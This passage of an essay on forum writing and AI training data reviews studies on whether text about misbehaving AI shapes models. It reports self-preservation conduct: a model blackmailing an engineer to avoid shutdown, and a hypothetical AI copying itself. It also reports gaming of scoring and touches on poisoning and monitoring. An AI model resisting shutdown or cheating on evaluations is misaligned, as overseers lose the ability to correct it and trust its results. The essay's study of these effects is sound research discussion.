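- The unreplaced comments were worth 0.75 × 400 = 300 hours.
- The private work is worth 500 hours.
- The net loss is 600 + 300 − 500 = 400 hours a year.

If the private work were worth 1,000 hours to the company's staff, the net gain would be 100 hours, but the forum's readers would still be 900 hours worse off.

Now suppose the writer only moves to another site and does no new private work. Readers lose 20% of the posts' value because some of them don't follow, and authors lose 90% of the comments.

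- The unreplaced posts were worth 0.5 × 240 = 120 hours.
- The unreplaced comments were worth 0.75 × 360 = 270 hours.
- The net loss is 390 hours a year.

In this example, moving to another site does almost as much harm as giving up public writing for a useful job, mainly because of the comments. The result depends on the numbers used, but a count of posts would miss most of the harm from the move, since the writer publishes as much as before.

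Private work is the hardest part to estimate because outsiders seldom see it, and people inside a company may not know whether a colleague's advice changed a decision. The shares *r* and *q* also depend on the kind of work, since an unusual argument may take years to reappear. Both shares should rise over time as other people notice the gap, if new writers keep arriving.

### Where new writers come from

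Gwern thought good new writers were scarce and asked where LessWrong's next generation was. He could think of few notable bloggers among the youngest adults. The newer writers he thought of, such as Henrik Karlsson and TracingWoodgrains, tended to be older and had been around for a while before they began writing more.

This was Gwern's impression, and he acknowledged that he might be out of touch. It's also hard to identify a new generation of writers early. Alexander had been posting on LessWrong for several years before he wrote "Meditations on Moloch", so some of the prominent writers of the 2030s may now be writing posts that get few upvotes and no comments.

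Lightcone's Inkhaven residency was a more direct way to get people writing. In November 2025, forty-one writers paid to spend the month at Lightcone's Berkeley campus and publish daily.

Their 212 posts on LessWrong averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's that month, and included 11 of the 20 posts with the most karma. They wrote 28% of the month's posts, so if quality had been equal, we would expect them to have written about 6 of the top 20. One reader felt that the topics had become much more varied since September, and that the most interesting discussions had moved back from quick takes to full posts.

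The karma figures are less impressive than they look, because the participants didn't put everything on LessWrong. If all 41 published daily for 30 days, they wrote 1,230 posts, and only about 17% of those appeared there. They probably chose pieces they thought the site's readers would like, so the comparison is between a selection of their work and everything other people posted.

The participants were also unusual in having enough time, money and enthusiasm for a month of writing, and some already had readers. They could also read and vote for one another's posts. Lightcone ran both the residency and the forum, and published these figures while asking for donations.

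Inkhaven doesn't seem to have pushed other authors out, since they still wrote 536 posts that month, more than the whole site's monthly average in 2024. But it isn't clear how many of the 212 posts were extra, because some participants would have written for LessWrong anyway.

A month of daily posts also can't show whether anyone became a regular writer. More than a year has passed since Inkhaven, so Lightcone could compare how often each participant published in the year before it and the year after. Participants may have been about to write more anyway, so a fairer test would compare them with similar applicants who didn't get a place. If a future residency has more suitable applicants than rooms, Lightcone could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups.

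It should count comments as well as posts. A forum that has lost its best critics also needs people who will read others' drafts and explain what is wrong with them. A similar residency could ask each participant to review five neglected posts a week, or to spend the month on an annual survey like the one Larks gave up.

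## Public posts as training data for AI models

Even a post with no comments may end up in the data that developers use to train AI models. A language model first learns from pretraining data, a very large body of text mostly from the public web. Programs called crawlers copy web pages, and the people who assemble the data strip out menus, discard duplicates and poor-quality pages, and combine the rest. Developers then train the model to predict this text token by token.

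In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern rates LessWrong as a good place to publish for AI models because crawlers can still reach it, and can use GreaterWrong if they lose access. He has doubts about Reddit because it charges fees that only a few big AI companies can afford, so its posts are missing from everyone else's datasets.

Suppose the training data contain thousands of descriptions of an AI system that finds out it is about to be shut down and secretly copies itself to another computer. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that AI systems in these stories tend to do this. Developers later train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to answer as a helpful assistant, and they usually tell it that it is an AI. If it then faces a shutdown itself, the stories could make it more likely to copy itself.

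Anthropic's "persona selection model" is a more general account of this process. According to this account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic is unsure how well this will describe future models, because longer post-training may make them less like characters.

### Turner's warning

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict posts about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. AI safety researchers who publish such posts would then be helping to cause the problem they describe.

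An earlier experiment at Anthropic gave the idea some support. Researchers trained some versions of Claude on invented articles in which Claude often cheats by exploiting flaws in how people score its work, and others on invented articles in which it never does. On a hard task with an incentive to cheat, the first group cheated more. But as AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out, the experiment used concentrated extra training on one message, and ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

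Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on small models, and finally try the best ones at an AI company. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

### The Alignment Pretraining experiments

Ten months after Turner's post, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reported the first controlled test. It compared four models that differed in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a second stage called midtraining.

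- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most of the documents about AI.
- **Misalignment upsampled:** ordinary text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, about 1% of the total.
- **Alignment upsampled:** ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well.

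The filter removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "MIRI", "transformer" or "HAL 9000", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The team replaced these documents with repeats of others, so the amount of text stayed the same.

To test the models, the team had Claude write 4,174 questions from AI safety texts, 2,671 of them based on articles and 1,503 on a textbook. The articles included company blogs, Joe Carlsmith's essays and podcast transcripts. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and must make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The team asked every question in eight formats, half with the answers reversed, because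 small models often favour the first answer.

Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents as news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. For each article question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system chose the aligned action in a similar situation, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The team produced none for the textbook questions, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

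The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the team told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% | 21% |
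| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The documents about misbehaving AI added 6 percentage points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress later.

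Timing also mattered. When the team added half a billion tokens of the misaligned documents only at the end, after midtraining, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time. After post-training, the rate was still 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AI at that stage instead lowered the rate to 1% before post-training and 9% after it. This matched the result of adding such documents throughout, but used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

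The treatment lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment after further training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Fictional stories about good AI systems worked much less well than documents closely matched to the questions. OLMo 2, a publicly available model of similar size that was not part of the experiment, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time under the same instructions. Its training differed in many respects, but its score suggests that developers can get the same result in other ways.

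Tice and colleagues write that *Alignment Pretraining* would not exist without essays by Turner, nostalgebraist, Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writer Janus. They also posted an early version on LessWrong. In that version, they had added the good documents only to filtered text, and readers asked whether the filtering was necessary. Follow-up runs showed that it wasn't, and the team made the unfiltered design the main result of the later version. They had also reported in the early version that further harmless training made models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour, but they found no such drift in the later one. The team later presented the paper at the ICML conference.

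### What this implies for existing forum posts

The comparison of synthetic documents is better controlled than the rest of the design, because the models' training data differed by only about 1%. It shows that text about AI can change how a small model answers multiple-choice questions about AI. But the team wrote the documents to match the article questions, and the textbook questions may cover many of the same situations. Forum posts seldom address such situations so directly. A typical post might spend 3,000 words on whether a system would deceive its developers and how they could find out.

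The filtered model is more relevant to ordinary web text, and its rate was 14 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model's. But the filter removed news about AI companies, technical articles and science fiction as well as AI safety writing. One document it removed was part of a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the 14-point difference, if any, came from removing LessWrong posts.

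The amounts of text also differ greatly. If LessWrong had 50,000 posts averaging 2,000 tokens each, they would total 100 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added 55 times as much synthetic text to the training data of each upsampled model. The forum's ideas also spread through news stories and other people's blogs, so its own text is only part of its influence. A direct test would train two models on the same data, except that the forum's posts would be removed for one of them. This would be affordable at the roughly $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimate for theirs, though distinguishing a small effect from chance would take several runs of each model. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each kind.

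### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) comes closest to a replication. The company's researchers started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then received extensive reasoning training but no safety training.

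On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On a more varied set of chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better. On tasks that took many steps, such as coding tasks the models could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more prominent to the model, which helps it learn good behaviour later. If that's right, posts about how AI could go wrong might even help a little.

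Anthropic had better results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. In an earlier test, its models had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that training on the documents and stories cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the documents had nothing to do with the test. In related experiments, models that started out better aligned remained better aligned through later training.

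Anthropic thinks the blackmail came mostly from pretraining, because a scaled-down version of its post-training barely reduced it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is a hypothesis, and Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that presented it as proven. Proving it would require removing such text from the pretraining data and seeing whether the blackmail stopped.

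*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training overrides what a model learned from earlier text. In its invented task, a model picks a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. One large model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

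This makes it less likely that scattered forum posts determine how a finished model behaves, since developers give it far more than 164 examples of what they want. But developers can't provide examples for every situation, and in the situations they leave out, the text a model was trained on earlier may still affect its behaviour. For two charter rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on first.

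### Filtering, marker strings and better examples

If the worry is justified, developers can remove the text, authors can mark it for removal, or developers can add better text.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, filtering did less than adding good examples, and doing both was only slightly better than adding examples alone. Filtering also removes useful knowledge. One of the team wrote on LessWrong that they didn't expect to recommend it, because a model with no knowledge of misalignment would be worse at helping alignment researchers and at explaining the risks to policymakers. A filter that checks documents one at a time also can't catch everything. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans described a model that learned harmless facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite composer, connected them to Adolf Hitler, and began to identify as him.

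An author can also add a canary string to a page, which is a long, random sequence of characters that would not appear elsewhere by chance. Developers can then search their data for the string and drop every page that contains it. This works only if developers choose to search, and it misses summaries and quotations that leave the string out.

Markers make most sense for text that becomes less useful once models have learned it. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when it is being monitored. Markers also make sense for descriptions of tests. Recent Claude models score perfectly on the blackmail test, but Silicon Canals notes that accounts of the test may have been in their pretraining data.

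For most writing about risk, adding better text looks more practical. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents for one experiment, so a developer can easily add enough text to outweigh the effect of what forum authors write or decide not to write.

### Should people write less about misalignment?

Daniel Kokotajlo posted the first comment on Turner's article. He agreed with its claims but wanted a prominent note saying that people should still openly discuss how AI could go wrong, and that the place to intervene was AI training. Turner at first thought this was too defensive, and said it was an empirical question whether public discussion did harm. He then added a note saying that AI pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would make little difference among trillions of other tokens.

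Another commenter argued that the warnings were useful even if Turner was right. If raw human text can produce dangerous AI, developers need to know that, and they can't find out unless somebody discusses it. Silence would be best only if the warnings were the sole harmful text. Even then it would be too late, because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exist.

People have often told Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project not to publish scenarios like *AI 2027*. The group replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that if the concern proves serious, companies should clean their training data. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the experiments support it fairly well. One more post probably does very little harm, while readers would certainly lose something if researchers stopped explaining the risks. Concern about training data is a weaker reason not to publish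 than the fear that a technical result will speed up AI development, since a single reader can act on a result.

### Gwern's case for writing more

Models learn facts, values and preferences from what people publish, so Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, thinks people who stop writing are erasing themselves from the future. He would pay to have his site included in training data. He also publishes his code with detailed explanations, so that every company's models become more useful to him. He expects early text to matter more as models begin to train on their own output, because it could influence everything that follows.

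Gwern's evidence is partly personal. He says that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style. He also says that current models sometimes adopt a "Gwern" character, a mentor who appears when the conversation turns to what the models are. Janus traces this character to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3, which he published when few other people were asking what it might be like to be a language model.

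A rough calculation shows why most authors shouldn't expect as much. Suppose someone has published 1.5 million words, or about 2 million tokens.

- In a dataset of 500 billion tokens, their share is 0.0004%.
- In one of 15 trillion tokens, it is one part in 7.5 million.
- Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens to cover 2,671 situations, or about 2 million tokens for each.

A lifetime of writing is therefore about as much text as the experiment used for a single multiple-choice question, and the experiment's dataset was far smaller than those of the leading companies. One author is very unlikely to make models in general noticeably more honest or cautious.

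An author's share of the data matters less when few other texts cover the same subject. If only three pages on the web explain some obscure result, a model's answer about it may depend heavily on one of them. Research on data poisoning suggests the same, since attackers seem to need roughly the same number of documents regardless of the dataset's size. These attacks usually link a behaviour to a rare phrase, and an author's name is also a rare phrase. Gwern's name is an extreme case because many other people quote and discuss him.

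Other bloggers accept only part of his argument. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander separates three aims: teaching models what you know, persuading them of what you believe, and giving them enough detail to simulate you later. He finds that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own old posts. This is encouraging for the first aim, though a chatbot could also find the posts by searching the web, without having trained on them. The whole idea left him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out". Sean Goedecke writes partly so that models will pass his ideas on to other people, but he thinks it is pointless to write to shape the models' personalities.

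A model can also learn what an author values without adopting those values, just as Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing the charter while choosing profit. A researcher could test Gwern's claim by training two small models, one with a particular author's pages and one without, and asking both about facts the author reported and choices the author would have made. Gwern suggests that writers ask whether a text is useful for a model to learn, and whether they would still write it if they knew a model could write it in four years.
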